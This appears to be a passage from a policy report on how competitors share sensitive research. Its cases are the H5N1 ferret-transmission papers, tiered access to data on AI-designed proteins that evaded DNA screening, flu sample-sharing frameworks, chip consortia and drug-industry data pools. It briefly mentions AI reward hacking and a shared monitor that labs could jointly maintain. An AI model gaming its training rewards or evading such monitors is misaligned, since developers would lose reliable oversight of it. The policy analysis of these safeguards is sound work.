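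The two cases are most alike in how hard it is to judge the purpose of research. An agreement that let labs work together on safety but not on capabilities would have the same problem as the exception for science in Article 7, since interpretability research and better training rewards can serve either aim. Auditors would do better to check a lab's actions, such as whether it releases the results it promised, than to rely on the research's stated purpose.

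## The bird flu papers and the sharing of virus samples

Antarctic survey data could help a company find oil. Influenza researchers have had to consider both the commercial use of what they share and the risk that someone could start an epidemic with it. In 2011 and 2012 they argued over two papers that might have helped somebody make a deadly virus. Indonesia had already stopped sending virus samples abroad in 2007, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia would be unable to afford.

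Both disputes concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997. People rarely catch it from each other, but it has killed more than half of those known to have had it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for the US Congress.

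### A request to leave out the methods

Before 2011 nobody knew whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread easily among mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each team made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu resembles the human disease in some respects. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal Nature.

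Health officials could use the results to look for similar changes in wild viruses and to plan vaccine stockpiles, but somebody else might use them to make a dangerous virus. Biologists call research that can be used in both ways "dual-use".

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, for advice. In the autumn of 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The US health department agreed in December, but it could only ask the journals to do this because it had no authority over them. It also promised to work on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. The editors of both journals wanted to know how this would work before they decided, according to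 Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

Members of the board defended their advice, which they called unprecedented in the life sciences, in a Science article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They admitted that the risk was hard to estimate, since it depended on what malicious people wanted and were able to do, but thought the possible harm was great enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing everything.

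On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made highly dangerous bird flu viruses spread better among mammals, and on any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that funded such research joined the pause. The researchers wanted to give governments time to discuss the problem. They had planned for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

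### How the advisory board came to reverse itself

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers because health officials urgently needed the information. They preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

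David Fidler, an expert on security law, pointed out in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the US government and the board member Paul Keim still opposed full publication after the meeting.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then both teams had revised and clarified their papers. The members saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

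NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought neither revised paper would let anyone cause harm in the near future, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's virus did appear to be both. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of the data soon, since the systems for monitoring wild viruses were too slow to catch a dangerous one before it spread. One dissenter later complained to NIH that the board's review had been flawed.

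The health department and the director of NIH accepted the new advice in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's after the Dutch government gave permission. Both papers had changed since the previous autumn, but neither journal removed the methods.

When the board reversed its position, it had new evidence, some of which remains secret, but it also had fewer choices. In December it had expected vetted scientists to get the details. By March officials had told its members that this was impossible, so they had to choose between publishing the work and withholding it from everyone. The reversal therefore does not by itself show that the first fears were exaggerated.

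### Why vetted access failed

No existing organisation could run the system the board had in mind. The participants in Geneva listed the questions that had to be settled first: who would qualify for access, who would judge the applications, how to deliver the details safely, and how to keep recipients from passing them on. Flu laboratories worldwide would need the information, and some of the countries where the virus was circulating had little reason to trust a list of approved recipients drawn up in Washington.

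The details were also hard to keep secret. Both teams had used well-known methods, so an expert could probably have worked out what was missing. The biosecurity expert Richard Ebright pointed out to Scientific American that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Scientists present unfinished work at conferences and discuss it with colleagues, usually long before a government takes an interest.

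Export law caused a less obvious problem. The United States restricts exports of technology, including technical information, that could help make weapons, but it exempts basic research that scientists share openly. Researchers lose this exemption if they agree to limit who can see their results. They may then need a licence to send a paper to a colleague abroad, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague inside the United States.

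Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly accepted the board's first recommendation, so export controls began to apply to their work. These controls made it easier to share the research with everybody than with a few hundred trusted people. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that, for the board's own March meeting, the government had to obtain American and Dutch licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their printed copies afterwards.

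Withholding the results also carried a diplomatic risk. The research had depended on virus samples that other countries had given to WHO's laboratories, and those countries had just agreed to new rules under which they would share in the benefits of such research. If the United States kept the results from them, they might stop sending samples. The board cited the need for international cooperation as one reason for changing its advice.

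The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal money might overcome the practical obstacles. The government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens, and could have built on that system. The WHO group and the board, including its six dissenters, expected to need managed access in future. But a government could hardly build such a system in a few months while two finished papers were on hold. After the dispute, Nature decided not to consider removing key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. The editors of Science supported the idea of an international access system.

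### The Dutch export licence

Even after the American board reversed its position, Fouchier needed the Dutch government's permission to submit his revised paper. Dutch officials worried that once Science had the paper, the US constitution would protect the journal's right to publish it. They therefore treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export that required a licence.

Fouchier at first planned to defy the order. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for the licence under protest, arguing that basic science was exempt, and received it in late April 2012.

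Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court on principle and lost in September 2013. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015, but on narrow grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the judges thought there was nothing left to decide, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and got it. After three years of litigation, Dutch scientists still had no clear answer about when they needed permission to publish.

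The licence requirement delayed Fouchier's paper by only a few weeks after the American decision. The delay shows that a government can control publication by one of its own researchers, at least for a while. But the Dutch government had no such control over Kawaoka, who worked in another country and had reached a similar result.

### A toxin sequence and AI-designed proteins

In 2013 researchers in California published the discovery of a bacterium that seemed to make a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. The sequence has since become public, and later tests found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

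Withholding was easier here than with bird flu, because only one team held the sequence and readers could not work it out from the published description. The researchers' reason for secrecy would also no longer apply once doctors had a treatment. But withholding the sequence made it harder for other laboratories to check whether the toxin was really new or untreatable.

Researchers at Microsoft and their partners built something closer to what the American board had wanted in 2011. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders so that nobody can buy the genetic instructions for a known poison. In 2023 the Microsoft team found in computer studies that AI tools for designing proteins could alter the sequences of dangerous proteins such as ricin enough for the screening software to miss them.

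The team told the affected companies first and worked with them confidentially for ten months on better software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this with computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until users can install a fix. The team published its paper in Science in October 2025, after the updates were in wide use.

The paper still left the problem of data and code that other scientists would need to check the results, but that could also help someone evade screening. The team placed this material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Access works as follows:

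1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an employer and the intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant and the project are legitimate.
3. The researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
4. IBBIS releases the material, which it has sorted into tiers ranging from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

IBBIS can open the material to everyone once the danger has passed. Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the service running permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Science accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access.

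The team succeeded where the US government had failed partly because it planned the restrictions while preparing the paper, when it still controlled the sensitive material. It also had money and a willing organisation. Defenders also needed the restricted files less urgently than flu laboratories had needed the H5N1 data, because the DNA companies already had the repaired software.

Microsoft's account comes from the people who designed the system. It doesn't include the number of applicants or rejections, or explain how IBBIS handles export law when an applicant lives abroad. The protection is also limited because the AI tools used to find the weakness were open source, so a determined expert could try to repeat the work without asking anyone.

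Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose different levels of access to AI systems that could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. They argue that vetting users would also make it possible to oversee how they use a tool after they receive it.

### Deciding before the experiment

NIH had funded both ferret studies but did not realise that the results might be dangerous until the teams submitted their papers. In March 2012 the US government therefore told its agencies to look for such risks when they chose and monitored projects. In its first review of its portfolio, NIH found 785 projects that used pathogens and toxins on the government's list. It classed ten as dual-use research of concern, including seven that involved influenza. If an agency was still worried after other precautions, it could classify the work, stop funding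 it or ask researchers to withhold details voluntarily.

The government has since moved much further towards stopping research before it begins. In 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause more severe disease. The White House followed with a 12-page policy in July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the fullest description of the policy.

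The policy bans federal funding for seven types of experiment. These include work that might help a pathogen spread or escape the immune system, and attempts to recreate extinct viruses such as the one that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. The ban also covers mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. An independent committee will now decide whether projects fall under the ban, instead of the funding agencies. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal money and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

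Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who wanted tighter regulation feared its vague wording would cause confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, thought it might be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

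Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed guidance. The ban covers only federally funded work, and the administration would need Congress to pass a law before it could regulate private research. NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules to cover all biological hazards, and took comments on a draft until 19 October (NIH, 2026).

Neel Nanda similarly argued that interpretability researchers should choose other projects if publishing the results would be harmful. A funding ban avoids having to keep a finished result secret, but it requires someone to predict the result, and experiments sometimes surprise researchers. In 2001, for example, researchers looking for a way to control pests accidentally found a change to mousepox virus that defeated vaccination in mice.

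### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collect flu viruses from around the world. The laboratories use the samples to track how the viruses change and to prepare strains for vaccines, which companies then develop and sell. For decades, countries sent their samples without asking for anything specific in return.

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples in 2007. Its government objected that companies in rich countries could get Indonesian viruses for free and use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. If a pandemic had come, richer countries would already have bought most of the supply.

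In terms of the sharing condition introduced earlier, Indonesia could expect almost no return from sharing its samples. It benefited somewhat from the network's warnings and advice, but so did countries that contributed no samples. Its refusal to share put everyone at greater risk, because the network could not track changes in viruses it never received, and this gave other governments a reason to negotiate.

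After several years of talks, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits on an equal footing. The main terms are these:

- Countries send samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to WHO's network.
- Laboratories that receive samples through the network involve scientists from the country of origin in their research and acknowledge them in publications.
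- Companies that want samples sign a contract with WHO. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their production in a pandemic, reserving part at an affordable price, or licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
- Companies that use the network also pay towards its work and towards preparations for a pandemic.

The contracts replaced a vague hope of fair treatment with a promise that WHO could try to enforce. Companies accepted because they needed the viruses, and because a commitment about a future pandemic requires little of them until one happens. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines on time or whether governments would allow the vaccines to be exported.

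WHO quickly saw that the ferret papers might damage this agreement. In December 2011 it reminded scientists that both teams had received their viruses through its network before the new rules took effect, and that future research would have to follow those rules. A country that had agreed to send viruses in return for benefits could reasonably object if foreign experts used those viruses to learn about a threat and then withheld the results.

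### Extending the exchange to other pathogens

The framework covers only influenza. During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries again waited for vaccines while richer ones bought up the early supply. WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left the details of access and benefit-sharing for an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) reports that the countries negotiating the annex missed their first deadline and, on 22 May 2026, gave themselves another year. In July, a group of African countries and the European Union presented competing plans. Both plans include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ over where to keep samples and data, who may use them and on what conditions, and when a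 user owes something in return.

Negotiators also disagree about how much to settle in advance. Some want the annex to contain complete standard contracts, while others want it to set minimum terms and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. A draft discussed in September left open whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another two weeks of talks in November, the countries reaffirmed their aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

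The exchange is harder to enforce for genetic sequences than it was for physical samples. Anyone can copy a sequence, and a company may combine data from many sources when it designs a vaccine. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that countries gain much bargaining power by making access conditional on benefits, because a company can often get the same pathogen or data elsewhere. Love also thinks the conditions would slow scientists who need to work together in an emergency.

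Love would instead impose the obligation when a company seeks approval for a vaccine or sells it. Regulators could then require a share for poorer countries without proving whose sequence the company had used. This would be easier to enforce, but it would depend on governments with large markets, which are often the ones that bought up vaccines for their own people.

### Telling misuse apart from competition

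The table compares who the secrecy was meant to exclude in three of these disputes. The cases about danger differ sharply from the case about money on this point.

| What someone withheld | Who was supposed to go without it | Who was still supposed to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods in the H5N1 papers | People who might misuse them | Other flu researchers and health officials |
| Data on AI-designed proteins | People who might misuse them | Scientists whom IBBIS had approved |
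| Indonesia's virus samples | WHO's network and the companies it supplied | Nobody, until the terms improved |

The officials who wanted to redact the H5N1 papers made no money from secrecy. They spent months trying to find a way to give other researchers the missing details, including scientific rivals of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Their failure is good evidence that misuse is hard to prevent, but little evidence about whether a company will share something that helps a competitor.

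The DNA screening project did involve competitors. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell DNA to many of the same customers. A Twist vice president who worked on the project also chairs the industry's screening consortium, so the firms were already used to cooperating. Better screening probably wins a DNA company few customers, while a disaster involving one company's product would bring suspicion and regulation on all of them. In that respect, the repair was more like von Hippel's example of chemical firms warning each other about dioxin than a fix for reward hacking that also makes a coding model better.

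Indonesia wanted a better return for the virus samples it shared. It was not worried about misuse, so no security measure would have changed its mind. An important difference from a frontier lab is that Indonesia supplied vaccine makers with raw material and did not compete with them. Still, its response suggests that an organisation may stop contributing to a common pool when others earn most of the money from it. A promise of goodwill was not enough to persuade Indonesia to resume sharing, and countries spent years writing contracts.

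AI labs would find such contracts hard to enforce for the reason Love gives about genetic sequences. One can seldom tell from a finished model which published training methods a lab used. A lab could therefore easily evade a rule that charged it for using a shared finding. A condition on selling any sufficiently powerful model would not require tracing the finding, but only a government could impose it.

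IBBIS offers a practical model for sharing findings that are dangerous but have little commercial value. Labs could agree in advance on an independent body to vet readers, rather than having to set one up after discovering something urgent, such as the weaknesses whose details Anthropic and OpenAI are now withholding. They would also need to deal with export law in advance, or lawyers might again leave them no option between publishing the details in full and withholding them from everyone.

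Managed access does much less to prevent commercial loss. An engineer at a competing lab may have a legitimate purpose, excellent security and a signed confidentiality agreement, and still remember a useful training method when designing the next model.

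## Semiconductor consortia in Japan, the United States and Belgium

Several times since the 1970s, chip makers have sent engineers to work alongside rivals' engineers in a shared laboratory, knowing that everyone would later use what they had learned at their own companies. They made this tolerable mainly by limiting what the engineers worked on together.

Chip manufacturers were most protective of process technology, the recipe for turning a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, into working chips. The recipe has more than a hundred steps, such as coating, patterning and etching. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) explain in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* that manufacturers often master a step by experiment rather than science, and find it hard to repeat on other machines or in another factory.

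### Japan's joint laboratory

In 1975 Japanese computer makers expected IBM to release a new generation of computers within five years. These would use very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more circuitry onto each chip. Japan's governing party wanted the country's companies to respond together. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, reports that the companies distrusted the plan but accepted it to get the subsidies.

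The VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), 43% of which the government provided as interest-free loans. The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. They divided the work between a joint laboratory with about 100 researchers and two group laboratories, one run by Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other by NEC and Toshiba.

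The joint laboratory worked only on technology that was basic and common to all five companies. Three of its six teams developed ways to draw finer circuit patterns, which every company would need whatever chips it made. A fourth studied silicon crystals, and the other two covered the basic parts of processing and testing. Applied work, which was closer to products, went to the group laboratories. The companies took about a year to agree on the joint topics, in open arguments that the managing director, Masato Nebashi, compared to a quarrel.

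The project produced more than a thousand patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16% named inventors from different companies. Patents are a rough guide to how much of the work was joint, since a company can keep a manufacturing technique secret instead of patenting it.

Even with safe topics, the researchers were cold to one another at first. The laboratory's head, Yasuo Tarui, had chosen them and asked the companies to lend them. Nearly every team mixed people from several firms. The managers added problems that concerned everyone, such as the warping of wafers, and opened all the research rooms to all staff on Saturdays. Nebashi spent much of the four years drinking with the researchers and listening to their complaints. The researchers' own companies continued to evaluate them, so that they would not feel cut off from their careers. The group laboratories,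 whose staff were scattered among the companies, exchanged little information.

Tarui said afterwards that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. Sakakibara thought that a clear target and a fixed end date had also helped. He relied heavily on interviews with participants, who had reason to be proud of the project. A broader study by Branstetter and Sakakibara (Mariko, not Kiyonori) supports the choice of topics. They compared companies' patenting before, during and after many government-sponsored consortia in Japan, and found that consortia worked best on basic research. They found weaker evidence that consortia worked less well when members' products competed more closely.

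American chip makers complained that the project kept its patents to itself. In January 1980 the Japanese government announced that they could license them.

### SEMATECH turns from processes to equipment

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1987 American chip makers formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), which soon had 14 members. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and many sent engineers to the consortium's site in Austin, Texas.

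SEMATECH originally planned to build an advanced factory, work out the best ways to make chips there, and teach them to its members. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), the first goal was factory-scale production of two kinds of memory chip with features 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Later phases would shrink the features to 0.5 and then 0.35 microns. The law that set up the funding did not let SEMATECH sell chips, which made it hard to imitate a busy commercial factory.

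SEMATECH's original plan depended on members sharing process technology. According to Ham and colleagues, SEMATECH changed direction in its second year mainly because members were reluctant to share processes that were critical to competing with each other. *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that members also didn't send their best engineers to the consortium. SEMATECH said it had made every effort to get competent people.

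Secrecy was probably only part of the explanation. Webre (1990) pointed out in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a study for the US Congress, that the members' processes differed so much that many could not have used a shared one. IBM was making chips with 0.8-micron features while Rockwell's were 1.8 microns, and by the time Rockwell reached 0.8, the lessons from a 0.8-micron process would be out of date. Texas Instruments was building a memory factory around techniques developed in Japan. But the members all bought largely the same kinds of machine. Robert Noyce, SEMATECH's first chief executive, said another reason was that American equipment makers had turned out to be in much worse shape than expected.

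SEMATECH therefore began paying suppliers to improve existing machines and develop new ones. It originally set aside 15% to 20% of its budget for outside research contracts. The 1990 plan set aside 35%, and in 1991 more than 60% of the budget went to equipment programmes. In a typical development contract, SEMATECH paid at most a third of the cost and the supplier owned the result. Members had the first right to buy the machine.

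At first, suppliers also had to wait a year before selling such a machine to anyone else. SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991 after non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, although members could still get new machines six to nine months early. This short head start gave companies a reason to pay dues, but it didn't keep the technology from the rest of the industry for long.

Secrecy was still a problem when SEMATECH helped suppliers, because equipment makers also competed with one another and worried that their designs would leak if SEMATECH tested rival machines in the same facility. SEMATECH moved most of the projects to the suppliers' own sites. It also faced complaints about favouritism. Robert Graham, who ran an equipment company without a SEMATECH contract, said that the consortium picked one supplier for each technology, usually the biggest.

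LSI Logic and Micron Technology left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. They complained that it had given up developing better manufacturing processes to give money to equipment companies instead. In other words, they wanted the research that other members had been unwilling to share.

Cost kept some smaller companies from joining. A company with $50 million in chip sales would pay 2% of those sales in dues, while one with $3 billion would pay 0.5%. Executives at small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

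AI labs would find a similar retreat harder, because they develop much of their own training software and share fewer suppliers. But when they buy training tasks from outside companies, they could jointly pay to make the tasks harder to cheat on. Each lab would get the same improved tasks and keep its training methods private.

### Did SEMATECH save money?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what SEMATECH's members gained. The "sharing" explanation is that SEMATECH let companies stop duplicating one another's research, so they should have spent less on research in total. The "commitment" explanation is that companies normally neglect research that would benefit their competitors and SEMATECH made them pay for it together, so they should have spent more, by at most their dues of about 1% of sales.

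The economists used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members, to estimate how research spending as a share of sales changed with membership. They controlled for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year.

Sematech membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in R&D spending as a share of sales. Irwin and Klenow applied a typical figure of 1.4 points to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and estimated a saving of about $300 million a year. They concluded that the evidence favoured shared research as the explanation, but argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy because companies gain from it anyway.

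Their model shows how little each joint project had to replace for members to save money. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of sales, and the government doubles the total. SEMATECH can then spend 28% of one company's sales. If each dollar it spends replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, then

saving, as a percentage of sales = 28θ − 1.

A saving of 1.4% implies a θ of about 0.09, meaning each joint dollar replaced only about nine cents of research at each member. Members still saved money because all 14 benefited from the same joint spending. Without the government's half, the same θ would have saved each member only about 0.2% of sales.

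But the estimate is shaky. In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang, two economists at the University of Texas, could not reproduce many of the results, even with the original data. They found that the published table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. One estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 points should have been 0.01. In the corrected results for the whole period, membership was associated with lower spending only when larger companies were given more weight.

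Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five years of data. Members still appeared to have cut their research somewhat, but the margins of error were wide and the estimates varied with the companies and years included.

They also doubted that a change in spending could show what kind of cooperation had taken place, because sharing can lead companies to do more research. In an invented example, two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research and $50 million of their own development to make a product worth $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $80 million and earns $20 million. Total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million, even though the companies have only avoided duplication.

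American chip makers recovered, and one SEMATECH member told Irwin and Klenow that the consortium had been a key part of the recovery. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing, for an investment in SEMATECH of about $17 million a year. However, the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH made its first chips in about 1989. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition. Demand was also shifting from memory chips to microprocessors, where American companies were strong. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery.

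### What the cooperative research law protects

SEMATECH could bring together most of the American chip industry partly because of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under antitrust law, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal whatever the reasons for them. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by their effects on competition instead.

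It also limits the damages that members might have to pay. Someone harmed by an antitrust violation can normally recover three times the loss. If the venture has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a successful plaintiff recovers only the loss, plus interest and legal costs.

The government can still sue to stop a venture covered by the law, and the members remain liable for harm they cause. The law does not protect competitors who exchange prices or customer information that the research doesn't need, or who use the venture as cover for dividing up a market. A 1993 amendment extended the protection to joint production if the main factories are in the United States and the companies' home countries treat American firms fairly.

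Companies had registered more than 575 consortia under the law by the end of 1995, according to Ham and colleagues, but that doesn't show how many needed the law. Before the amendment, Webre noted that American companies had been announcing almost one joint production venture a week even without special protection. He thought an adversarial business culture was a more likely obstacle than the law, and warned that ventures covering a whole industry could lead to collusion.

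Felstead suggests modelling protection for AI labs on existing laws of this kind. Joint work on a fix for reward hacking would fit the 1984 law fairly easily because it is plainly research, but an agreement to delay a product would be much harder to fit. In either case, the law would make sharing less risky but would give a lab no reason to share its best methods.

### IMEC's classes of results

IMEC, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, works with many competing chip makers and equipment suppliers at once but doesn't sell chips itself. Its contracts sort the results of a programme into classes, each with different rules about what is shared and what stays private. The table shows the basic scheme, using an invented chip maker that joins a programme on etching a new material.

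| Class | Who owns it | Who can use it | The chip maker's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background: what IMEC already knew | IMEC | Partners, under licence, as far as they need it to use the programme's results | IMEC's existing etching recipe |
| Shared results | IMEC and the partner whose staff helped to produce them | Both owners, and the programme's other partners under licence | A change to the recipe that leaves fewer defects |
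| Exclusive results | The partner | Only that partner | Settings tuned to its own transistor design |

The chip maker pays to join and gets a licence for IMEC's existing recipe. It then sends an engineer to work with IMEC staff in Leuven, and the engineer finds that a different gas mixture leaves fewer defects. IMEC and the chip maker own this improvement together, and neither has to pay the other to use it. IMEC can also license it to the other partners, some of which compete with the chip maker. In return, the chip maker gets access to results that other partners' engineers helped to produce.

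Finally, the chip maker wants to adapt the recipe to a transistor it has not yet announced, so it pays for a separate project whose results it alone owns. Each partner therefore has a different combination of shared and private technology, and can still build a product that its competitors don't have.

This approach allows more sharing than the VLSI project's rule, because work close to a product can stay in the shared lab. But the partners must agree on the boundary before they know the results. Otherwise a partner could claim any unusually valuable result as exclusive, and the others would soon do the same.

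A similar contract could cover a defence against reward hacking. An independent centre would contribute a basic monitor, and labs would share the improvements their staff made to it at the centre. Each lab would own the version it adapted to its own training system. A lab would have to be confident that its engineers could work on the shared monitor without revealing how it trains its models. That may be difficult, because the most useful examples of reward hacking come from real training runs.

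### What happens when public money ends

Federal funding for SEMATECH stopped in 1996, after the government and the members had each contributed about $850 million. The consortium cut its research and opened some projects to European, South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Its annual budget fell from $200 million in most of the subsidised years to about $160 million in 1997 and 1998, but companies now paid all of it, which was more than they had paid in total when the government matched their dues. Flamm and Wang considered this the only certain evidence that many members found SEMATECH worth having.

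By then the industry also had a project too expensive for any one company. Manufacturers wanted to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre wafers, which hold more chips. Developing the new machines would probably cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change alone, and both said the cost had outweighed the benefit of getting the machines first.

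In 1995 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary for this work, and 13 companies from seven countries funded it themselves. The subsidiary tested suppliers' machines against common standards, left development to the suppliers, and claimed no patents.

Cooperation also let many companies make the same mistake at once. An industry slump and unexpected improvements to the older wafers delayed the switch to newer wafers by years. Suppliers that had followed the timetable spent $25 million or more on each machine and had hardly any customers until at least 2002, which left them worse off than suppliers that had ignored it.

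The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a more recent attempt at shared American research, did not get as far. Congress provided for it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and a non-profit called Natcast was to run it, almost entirely with federal money. In 2025 the Commerce Department, under a new administration, withdrew Natcast's funding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the previous administration had set up Natcast unlawfully.

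The decision is weak evidence about whether chip companies valued the center, because they never got to choose between paying for it and losing it. SEMATECH's members faced that choice after nearly a decade of subsidies, when they knew what they were getting. A government could also subsidize the start of a shared safety center for AI labs, but the center would be less vulnerable to a change of administration if the labs paid a substantial part of the cost from the beginning.

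## Drug companies' shared targets, toxicology data and models

SEMATECH's members found it easier to cooperate on machines they all bought than on their own manufacturing recipes. Drug companies have similarly paid for research on genes and proteins that anyone can use, but they normally keep secret the molecules they hope to sell. Since 2010 they have also found ways to learn from one another's molecules without fully revealing them.

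### From a target to a medicine

Nearly all modern drugs work by binding to a protein, which researchers call the target. A company first looks for a protein that plays a part in a disease, often with the help of genetics. It then searches for a small molecule that binds to the protein, and its chemists adjust the molecule until it binds well and seems safe. The company tests the best candidates in animals and then in people before it can apply to sell the drug. The process takes 10 to 20 years on average, Aled Edwards of the Structural Genomics Consortium told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

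| Stage | What companies want to know | Joint project | Who can use the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a target | Where people's DNA differs | SNP Consortium | Anyone |
| Studying the target | The shapes of proteins | Structural Genomics Consortium | Anyone |
| Designing a molecule | What a molecule binds to, and how it behaves | MELLODDY, AI Structural Biology Network | Participants, who get a trained model but no data |
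| Testing in animals | Which molecules cause harm | eTOX | Members, sometimes without the molecule's structure |

Drug companies stop publishing openly at about the point where they have a molecule of their own. They have still let partners read some results from animal tests, which come after design, while keeping their design data private. Many of the molecules tested had already failed and were no longer being developed.

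### Publishing research so that nobody can own it

In the early 1990s, drug companies faced the prospect that other firms would patent large numbers of genes. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes two opposite responses. In May 1993 SmithKline Beecham agreed to a $125 million deal for exclusive access to gene fragments collected by Human Genome Sciences. Merck began paying academic researchers in 1994 to find such fragments and put them in public databases, starting with $10 million. Publishing a discovery generally stops anyone else from patenting it, so Merck was making sure that no supplier could charge it for those fragments.

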